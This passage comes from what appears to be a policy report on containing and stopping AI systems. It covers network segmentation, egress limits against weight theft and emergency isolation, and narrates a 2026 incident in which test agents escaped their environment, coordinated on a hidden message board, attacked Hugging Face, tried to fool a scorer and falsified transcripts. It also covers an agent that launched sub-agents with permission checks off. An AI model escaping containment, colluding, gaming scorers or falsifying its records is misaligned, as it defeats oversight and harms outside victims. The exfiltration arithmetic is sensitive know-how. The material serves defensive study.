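Much of the vocabulary for segmenting networks comes from factories and power stations. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, owners group equipment with similar security needs into *zones*. Each connection between zones is a *conduit* with its own security requirements. The owner works out what an attack on each zone could do and sets a target level of protection, from 1 (against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (against skilled attackers with large resources). The standard distinguishes this target from the level the zone achieves. An oversight body could likewise set the target in an order and have an inspector measure the shortfall.

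In the Dublin case, the payroll company could put the agent's machines in a zone of their own, with these invented rules:

| Connection | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agent's machines to the model's programming interface in California | Allow, to that address only |
| Agent's machines to the payroll database | Allow, for reading and entering pay records |
| Agent's machines to the bank | Refuse; a separate server sends payments after a person approves them |
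| Engineers' management computers to the agent's machines | Allow, from two named computers |
| Everything else, in either direction | Refuse |

*Deny by default* means refusing any connection the rules do not mention. It would have blocked the agent's first direct attempt to contact the hospital in Nairobi. A list of forbidden addresses would not have, because nobody in Dublin had heard of the hospital. The permitted connection to California is still a risk. If the operator offers a web-browsing tool on its own servers, the agent can use it to reach the internet, and the Dublin firewall will record only ordinary traffic with the model. The company would have to ask the operator to switch that tool off.

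CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) recommends much smaller network segments than most organisations use. A traditional network might put every server in a data centre into one segment, so a compromised office computer could reach them all. With *microsegmentation*, each server can contact only the servers it needs for its task. The guidance builds on *zero trust*, an approach set out by the US standards agency NIST in 2020, in which a connection isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the building.

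A gatekeeping program or device intercepts each request and requests a decision from a central service. The service can base its decision on who is asking, from which machine and at what time, and it can check again while the connection is open. In CISA's example, an employee who connects after hours from an unknown device abroad may get less access than they would at the office. The payroll company could similarly let its agent open the salary database only during the monthly pay run.

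The gatekeeper can sit in a network device, in software on each machine, or in the cloud layer that runs many virtual machines on one computer. Software on the machine can collect the most detail about what each program is doing. But an intruder who gains full control of the machine may be able to disable that software, so a machine that runs an AI agent should have at least one barrier outside it. CISA advises designers to work out how an adversary could bypass each barrier, and to monitor any bypass they cannot block.

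A *data diode* is a link that carries data in only one direction. It has a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. This suits it to sending logs out of a sensitive zone. A model that serves customers needs traffic both ways, so its designers would have to pair two diodes and check what crosses each. Data can cross even an air gap, because people still carry it in and out on physical media. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, could spread on USB drives to machines with no internet connection.

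### Cutting off a segment in an emergency

Suppose an order to isolate the agent reaches Dublin at 2 am. The engineers first find out what the agent's machines are connected to. A network diagram shows only what somebody designed, perhaps years ago, so they compare it with *flow records*, which list the addresses that have exchanged traffic, and when. Besides the expected connections, the records might show a nightly backup to a cloud service and a link to the rented machines in Singapore. These connections also show what isolation will interrupt. If it will stop salaries from going out at 6 am, somebody has to arrange another way of paying people.

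The engineers then apply prewritten rules that block all traffic into and out of the segment except through their own management channel and to the log store. Many firewalls check only new connections, so the engineers have to end established ones separately. They do not have to stop the agent yet. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely, and investigators may learn something from watching it.

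The management channel lets engineers work on the machines after all other connections are closed. It needs its own equipment and logins, and the agent's machines must not be able to start a connection to it. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The company's separate channel for such cases also failed, so the company had to send engineers to the buildings. An operator should therefore test the channel while the main network is switched off.

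Blocking all outgoing traffic also blocks the messages that machines send to a central log store. A data diode can let those messages through without giving the agent a way to receive instructions. The store should allow new entries but prevent changes to old ones. The engineers also copy the working memory of the affected machines before anyone restarts them.

Next, the engineers test the boundary. From inside the segment, they try to contact a computer of their own outside it by every route on the map, including the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Then they try to reach the segment from outside. Every attempt except those through the two permitted channels should fail. Having a model look for gaps is useful beforehand, but the engineers should not ask the hijacked agent to do it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators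 to have a model probe its own test environment before they use that environment, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment.

After that, the engineers watch for traffic that should have stopped. False alarms are less of a problem than in the earlier example of a million sessions, because an isolated segment has almost no legitimate outgoing traffic. Even one unexplained message that gets through deserves investigation. Blocked attempts are weaker evidence of a problem, because the machines will keep requesting routine software updates.

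These steps might take a few hours if the segment already exists, but creating one takes much longer. CISA divides the work into four phases: choosing what to separate, finding what it depends on, writing the rules and deploying them. A team that skips the second phase can easily cut off something vital. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which included setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Most teams met their targets only by early summer.

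An emergency order can therefore close an existing network boundary but can hardly create a new one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argued similarly that governments must develop the infrastructure for stopping AI work in general before they need it. They saw no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting work at data centres, for example by limiting the connections between chips, but judged that securing model weights still needed significant effort. Before an emergency, an oversight body would have to require connection maps, prepared rules and regular drills.

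### How long two terabytes take to leave

A limit on outgoing traffic can also slow the theft of a model. For example, if a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them out over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second in about 27 minutes, possibly before anybody has read the first alarm. Over a link limited to 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about 185 days.

The operator cannot set the limit as low as it likes, because customers' answers leave by the same route. A service that sends out 40 gigabytes of text a day needs an average of about 3.7 megabits a second, and with a lower limit some users get no answer. The limit also has to allow for busy hours, when traffic might be three times the average.

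| Limit per second | Time for the weights to leave at full speed | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | None |
| 100 megabits | About 2 days | None |
| 11 megabits | About 17 days | Just enough for the busiest hours |
| 3.7 megabits | 50 days | Delays at busy times |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | Nearly three-quarters of the text cannot get out |

A thief who used the link's full capacity would cut off the customers and be noticed, so a more patient one would use only what they leave free. At 11 megabits a second, the link can carry about 120 gigabytes a day, of which the service uses 40. With the other 80, the thief could remove the weights in 25 days. A daily limit of 50 gigabytes would leave the thief only 10, and the theft would take 200 days. A daily limit is therefore useful alongside a speed limit, and it need not slow the service at busy times.

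Both limits have to cover every site that holds a copy of the weights. If ten data centres each allow 10 spare gigabytes a day, a thief could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 20 days. A thief willing to accept a compressed, slightly less accurate copy a quarter of the size would need only five days. The limit gives defenders time to notice the theft, but this helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic.

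Even a strict bandwidth limit would not have protected the hospital in Nairobi. If one login attempt takes 5 kilobytes of outgoing traffic, a link limited to 1 megabit a second can carry 25 attempts a second, or more than two million a day. Rules about permitted destinations stop such an attack. A bandwidth limit protects large files but not ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods behind a model.

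### What Anthropic has put in place

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold its weights. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is copying the weights, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected to lower the permitted rates of outbound traffic over time, until a thief already inside its systems would find it very hard to extract the weights before being detected. As a side benefit, according to the accompanying report, setting the limits forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

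The controls were still in place in 2026. In February, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the illustrative figure of 2 terabytes is realistic. It also listed network segmentation and a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials. Bandwidth limits and segmentation were again among the ten controls listed in the company's August risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without indicating which six.

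None of these descriptions gives the limit, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for Claude. Withholding the figure is sensible when the readers include potential thieves. But an oversight body would need both the figure and the caveats, because a public list can make a control with a large exception look the same as a complete one.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to refuse internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them, and that it kept some of its technology on offline systems.

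### Security levels for model weights

How strong these barriers should be depends on who might try to steal the weights. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels that AI companies and researchers now commonly refer to. These levels are separate from the four in IEC 62443, although both are abbreviated SL.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should withstand |
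|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Irregular's summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Network segmentation obstructs only some of them. For example, it does little to stop a bribed employee whose job includes handling the weights.

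Anthropic's protections come closest to SL3. Anthropic designed them to resist criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not state attackers who target the company with new techniques, nor insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that the company did not meet the higher standard and says that no other frontier developer did either. A state agency determined to steal a leading model might therefore succeed.

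The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the highest security level, appeared in May. One architecture for a network at this level has no outside connection. It keeps the model weights in enclaves, each within a single building, and staff must hand-carry data on encrypted physical media when a transfer exceeds the enclave's outgoing limit. AI models would run research experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, because it normally requires constant exchanges of data.

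### Evidence from break-ins and AI tests

The 2017 break-in at the American credit agency Equifax supports the case for segmentation. The intruders entered through a website where customers could dispute their records. The US Government Accountability Office found that Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another, so the intruders could reach databases unrelated to that website. They took personal data on more than 145 million people. Equifax had a device for inspecting its encrypted network traffic, but the device was letting traffic through unchecked because a digital certificate had expired. Staff discovered the intrusion soon after they renewed the certificate, about 76 days after it began.

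Ireland's health service had a similar weakness. An intruder infected one workstation in March 2021 and launched ransomware across the service eight weeks later. In a review for the health service, the consultancy PwC attributed the scale of the damage partly to the flat design of the national health network and to administrators' permissions that nobody had mapped.

Both investigations reconstruct the route that intruders took, but they cannot show that closing it would have stopped them, since people who have weeks to explore a network may find another. Published cases are also a biased sample, because when a boundary stops an intruder at the first machine, there is seldom a disaster to investigate. There is good evidence that missing boundaries make a break-in worse, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much time a good boundary gains.

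In several of the best-documented AI failures of 2026, the network boundary was open. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened because somebody had mistakenly left internet access on in an outside evaluator's test environment, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false.

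Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access in a test in late July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. The test gives some idea of what can happen without a closed boundary when a model's usual safeguards are off, but it did not measure how well such a boundary would hold.

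Anthropic ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal evaluations to see how well closed boundaries had held. Where it had used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic was checking its own work, and the monitors could have missed a break-out that looked like ordinary activity. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped through a previously unknown flaw. These cases suggest that configuration errors are the more common danger, and that a second barrier is needed for the rarer cases where a model breaks through the first.

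### What an air gap would cost

The 400 scientists want developers to isolate frontier models at first, and Anthropic now requires something close to this for tests of a model's hacking ability. By default, these tests must run in a closed environment that connects only to the model's interface, and the access keys must stay outside it. That connection has a single, known purpose, but it means the environment is not fully air-gapped. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic discusses with the evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond its task.

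Isolating a company's whole research network would be much harder, because researchers download software, exchange data between sites and work from home. In 2024, SecurityWeek quoted the RAND report's judgement that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and reported that some of the necessary measures could take five years. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

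By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run some models for use in such environments soon. It had focused on how the work would function and had not built physical security to match. The company has not said how much productivity it lost, which would be the most useful figure for judging the scientists' demand.

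RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about running a finished model securely than SecurityWeek's account of the earlier report. Its design uses strict partitions and data diodes, and RAND maintains that builders could start now with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it could not support a chatbot that the public can use from any phone. RAND therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

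Isolation can also make supervision harder. Anthropic supplies versions of Claude to US government users on separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. In February 2026, it acknowledged that it did not monitor how these versions were used. The users have security clearances and work from approved networks, which reduces some risks. But if one of the models began to misbehave, Anthropic might be among the last to find out. An oversight body that ordered an air gap would need an inspector inside the isolated network, or at least a one-way link that carried logs out.

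The scientists' proposal is reasonable for testing dangerous abilities and for storing weights that nobody is using. For training and everyday research, the case for it depends on the productivity figures that Anthropic is collecting. For a model already in public service, it is more practical to demand deny-by-default rules and a limit on outgoing data.

### How boundaries fail

People forget about network links, such as a connection a supplier made for a repair or a temporary route a team opened to another office. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to several models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but one of the models, Mythos Preview, had been within the contractors' reach for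 about two weeks. Anthropic could not close the route until it knew the route existed.

Copies of the weights can also exist outside the protected zone, where a bandwidth limit at the data centre does not protect them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, mentions that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

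Shared identity services are harder to spot because they do not look like a gap on a network map. Two zones may have no direct connection and still rely on the same service to check passwords. An intruder who controls that service can log in to both as an apparently legitimate user. Engineers who isolate a zone may also find that they can no longer log in to it. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped almost every server that managed the company's logins. Maersk recovered the data from a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it. An operator can avoid relying on such luck by keeping an offline copy of its login data and a few emergency accounts that work without the shared service.

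Exceptions are perhaps the most common failure. An engineer bypasses a rule to meet a deadline and nobody restores it. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its own controls, and bypasses of them, as work still to do. The following year, an employee at the company gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that monitoring covered neither the employee nor these agents, so the company discovered them only through the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

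A network bypass can also hide the evidence of its own effects, as a bypass of an AI model's filters did at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled filters on the model's answers for contractors who rated them, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting also disabled the log of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

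In an emergency, people soon ask for exceptions to the network restrictions. By 5 am in Dublin, the finance department will want the payroll database reconnected for an hour, and the request may be justified. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each request for access to its model weights, and the permission ends automatically after a limited time. The same procedure would work here. The engineers could open a single connection from the database to the payment server, keep the agent's machines isolated, and set the rule to expire at 6:30.

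## Stopping a system that is acting outside its limits, and restoring service

By morning the Dublin engineers have contained the hijacked agent by closing network links, but it is still running, and the second agent, in Singapore, is still trying passwords at the hospital in Nairobi. The people who control the machines have to stop both agents without destroying the traces of what they did. Later, someone has to decide when the payroll company can safely use an agent again.

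Many security teams work from NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61. Revision 3, published in April 2025, replaced a 2012 version that described a cycle in which an organisation drew its lessons at the end. NIST now groups its advice under the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and expects organisations to keep improving their defences during an incident. It recommends containing an incident, removing its cause, preserving the evidence and checking systems before they return to service, but leaves the technical steps to each organisation.

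### From the task queue to the power switch

Engineers should stop new tasks before they shut down the agent. A scheduler program usually assigns the tasks and starts a replacement when an agent crashes. If the scheduler is still running when engineers shut down the agent, it may start a new one with the same instructions within seconds.

Next, the engineers revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in to other systems). Changing a password is often not enough, because the service may already have issued a token that stays valid for hours and has to be cancelled separately. Losing a *signing key*, the secret a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine, is worse, because anyone with a copy can make new tokens until the service replaces the key. The engineers also need to work quickly. If they revoke 20 credentials one at a time, at three minutes each, the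 last one keeps working for an hour, and the agent could use it to create accounts that aren't on anyone's list.

The operator and the payroll company then switch off the tools they each control. After that, the agent can still compute but can do very little with the results.

At this point the engineers can either freeze the agent's machines or power them down. Cloud companies run most customers' work on *virtual machines*, simulated computers that share a physical one. The software that manages them can pause a virtual machine and copy its working memory to disk. This stops the agent, lets investigators read the commands and keys it was holding, and allows the engineers to resume the machine if the alarm was false. The copy usually leaves out the AI chips' memory, but the operator's records of requests and answers can supply much of the missing information.

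Freezing a system is only as reliable as the software that manages it. If an agent has taken control of the physical computer, it may be able to undo the pause or falsify the copy, so it is safer to cut the power. Cutting the power erases the working memory, and someone also has to make sure the machine does not restart by itself.

Copying memory also takes time. Suppose an agent runs on 100 servers with a terabyte of memory each, and all the copies must pass through one link that carries 10 gigabits a second. Saving everything would take about 22 hours. The cloud company could instead freeze all 100 servers at once and copy the memory of five in a little over an hour. If customers urgently need the other 95, the company could switch them off without copying their memory.

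The search for copies starts at the same time. Comparing fingerprints finds only exact copies of the weights, not compressed or retrained ones, so investigators also look for the addresses an agent contacts, the accounts it uses and the payment card that rented its machines. In the Dublin case, the flow records show a link to Singapore, and the cloud company there can check whether the same card paid for other machines.

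Responders should warn victims and other likely targets before this search is finished. The warning should include times, addresses and account names so that recipients can search their own logs. Responders should send it through a channel that the agent cannot read. In the Hugging Face attack, agents obtained working credentials for the company's internal messaging system, so they might have been able to read any discussion of the response there.

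To preserve evidence, one engineer should record every action and its time, starting with the first command. Without this record, investigators may be unable to tell the responders' commands from the agent's.

No single company can carry out all of these steps.

| Who | What they can stop | What they usually cannot see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator of the model | Accounts, requests to the model, tools on its own servers, its own tests | Stop scripts on a customer's machines or copies of open weights |
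| Cloud provider | Rental accounts and virtual machines, which it can freeze or delete | See what a customer's agent is meant to do, or reach machines at other providers |
| Data-centre owner | Power and network cables | Tell one tenant's jobs from another's, so a power cut may hit innocent tenants |
| Victim | Its own passwords, keys and network links | Find out who runs the attacking system |

An emergency order has to go to whoever holds the right control. For the second agent, that is the cloud provider in Singapore, which can freeze a few virtual machines. The building's owner could only cut power to whole racks.

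### How the source of the Hugging Face attack stayed unknown

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of such a response, and for most of it the developer did not know that its own agents were the attackers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They got past the boundaries of the test environment and used logins that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give this sequence:

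| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test run | |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and resume testing | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 to 13 July | No one notices the attack | Agents break into production systems over a weekend |
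| 13 to 16 July | | Staff detect the intrusion, rebuild machines, revoke credentials and tell the police |
| 16 and 17 July | The company asks, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data | The company publishes the breach without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about internal systems leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials and get in touch | Staff confirm that the credentials match |

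So nine days passed between the first break-in and the discovery of its source. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its own part when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found an address belonging to OpenAI during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July.

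The scale became clear only in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

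Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The attack on Hugging Face stopped six days before the alert of 19 July, so OpenAI's emergency response did not end it. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The response did end a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

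In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The same day, the company blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the test environment's outgoing traffic. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models most involved and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found one more version of the model still running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed it for six days even though it owned all the machines and had strong reason to search them thoroughly. A search across several countries and cloud providers would probably miss more.

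### The decision to let the test run

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others, including the alert of 27 June. Responders correctly found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, perhaps because it was a hacking test and they expected to see hacking.

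OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have stopped the tests at about 12:33 on 19 July, some two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

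OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system after the event. A page alone would not have been enough, since people did receive an alert in June and understood much of what it meant. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly, provided that staff do not learn to call an alert false whenever it comes from a test.

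### What an international body could have added

Neither company could easily have identified the source alone. Hugging Face had the attacker's commands and, by 20 July at the latest, an address belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know there was a victim. On 16 July, a body that both companies trusted could have sent the suspicious addresses and account names to every large AI operator and asked each to search its logs.

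That might have saved up to four days, or less if Hugging Face had not yet found the address. The attack was already over by then, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before the losses of 19 July, and other owners of exposed credentials would have heard sooner.

To prevent the attack, the body would have had to know about the internal service that agents took over before 5 July. If the EU Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, the report would have been due on 10 July, one day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Ortega's proposed 24-hour limit would have made it due on 6 July, before testing resumed. It is uncertain whether either rule would cover a compromise that, as far as anyone knew, had stayed inside one company.

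A prompt report might also have left out important facts, because OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. An outside expert might have asked why supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other, or might have accepted the explanation that this was part of a test. The restart on 7 July was probably a better opportunity for outside intervention. If OpenAI had needed an inspector's approval to resume, it would have had to convince someone with no stake in the test schedule that the danger was gone.

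An international body could also have helped the victim investigate. Hugging Face first gave its attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware or staff. An oversight body could keep a suitable model ready for victims to use.

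The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the incident, but it advises governments and cannot give orders. It published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel warned that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. dpa-AFX reported the panel's concern that agents may come to understand safeguards and plan around them. That would weaken any stop procedure an agent could read about in advance, which is a reason to keep some details of the procedure secret and to rehearse it against agents that resist.

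### What OpenAI paused, and when it resumed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. It then spent two weeks strengthening the research environment and halted reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so agents often need to run code and use tools during training.

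OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, after smaller runs had resumed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company's plan to use these smaller runs to test its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes a partial pause.

On 20 September, OpenAI paused again, stopping the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

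During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environment. The company acknowledges in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a capable and persistent agent could find a difficult route. The model behind most of the July attack stood out for its persistence.

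The evidence that the September repairs were sufficient comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

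### Why the first repair did not hold

OpenAI had already restored service too early once, in July. On 5 and 6 July its staff took the compromised service offline, saved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found. Staff also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service had come online.

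The repair closed one route, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another, because OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The internal model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the forbidden internet access were available. It may have learned to look for such openings, though the timing alone does not prove this.

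NIST's guide advises removing the cause of an incident and restoring the system from a verified backup. This works when an intruder has infected a healthy system, because a clean copy of the software exists. But if the harmful behaviour comes from the model's training, the approved copy of the weights will behave in the same way, and a fingerprint check will only confirm that nobody has altered the model. The developer then has to retrain the model, keep it under much tighter limits or stop using it. OpenAI stopped using the internal model and moved its weights to restricted storage.

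SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, points out that most response plans assume an attacker who pauses between phases, gets tired of failure and leaves genuine traces. The agents in July did not pause or tire, and some of their evidence was false. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Responders should therefore check an agent's transcript against network or server logs that the agent could not change.

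NIST's advice is still useful for most of the work. Incidents involving AI still require responders to revoke credentials and rebuild infected machines, and OpenAI's responders did both. But the guide is written mainly for the organisation that suffers an incident, while in July the organisation that most needed a response plan was the one whose tests were causing the harm.

### Removing the threat before lifting the measure

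An order should stay in force until there is evidence that the system will be unable to do the harm after the restrictions end. This is called *neutralisation*, and what it requires depends on where the threat came from.

In Dublin, an intruder misused a sound model. The payroll company has to find out how the intruder got in, close that route, replace every credential the agent could have read, and rebuild its machines from clean copies. The operator has to check for other accounts under the intruder's control. In Singapore, the cloud provider can delete the second agent and close the account that paid for it. Anyone can download the open-weight model again, so the order there should cover the intruder's machines and accounts rather than the model.

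Material that agents leave behind can help later agents gain access. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and instructions that earlier agents had left in the service's stored files. They used these to make themselves administrators again, without a hidden program that a malware scan might have found. A clean-up that removed the original agents but left the key in use would have failed.

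If the payroll company must account for everything the intruder did before it can use an agent, its staff might have to process salaries by hand for months. A restricted restart lets some of the work resume while the investigation continues.

### Restarting in safe mode

*Safe mode* means running a system with only the functions it needs for essential work and with a person checking what it does. For the payroll agent, a return to service could have four stages:

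| Stage | What the agent may do | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Process invented pay records with no outside connection | Thousands of runs, including attempts to hijack it, without a forbidden action |
| Safe mode | Read real records and prepare changes, each of which a person approves | One monthly pay run without unexplained traffic |
| Partial service | Enter changes for one department, within a low quota | A second pay run, with an outside reviewer checking the logs |
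| Normal service | Carry out all its former tasks under the improved network rules | Monitoring continues |

If the agent takes a forbidden action at any stage, the engineers should return it to the closed test. They also need to keep the isolation rules and the stop procedure ready, because a staged return helps only if they can reverse each stage quickly.

A small number of test runs can easily miss misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs will all be clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the British test mentioned earlier, models with internet access took unsanctioned action in about 8 per cent of runs. An agent that misbehaved that often would pass a test of 20 runs nearly one time in five. Engineers need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that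 it is below 1 in 10,000.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many agents will run. At that rate, a payroll agent that runs once a day would misbehave about once in three years, but a laboratory that launches 20,000 agents in one experiment should expect 20 to misbehave. In July, a few agents were enough to set up a message board that hundreds of others joined. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is false if agents can communicate, and that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. After a clean test, developers should take only the next small step in restoring service and keep monitoring on.

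OpenAI's restart in August had some of these features. The company resumed small runs while holding back the largest one, and it approved each kind of work separately, with its own network limits and monitoring. It also kept ExploitGym switched off internally. Even so, the configuration error in September went unnoticed until a model had used it. The gap was probably in testing the surrounding network, which the red-team exercise addressed later that month.

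Someone also has to approve each stage. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. The team waiting to resume work should not be the one that gives approval. The oversight body could list the conditions for restarting in its emergency order, as CISA did for the Ivanti devices, and ask an independent evaluator to confirm that the operator has met them.

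### The incident report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it identified its agents as the source. The independent investigation appeared the same day. The technical report is 37 pages long and the independent investigation is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

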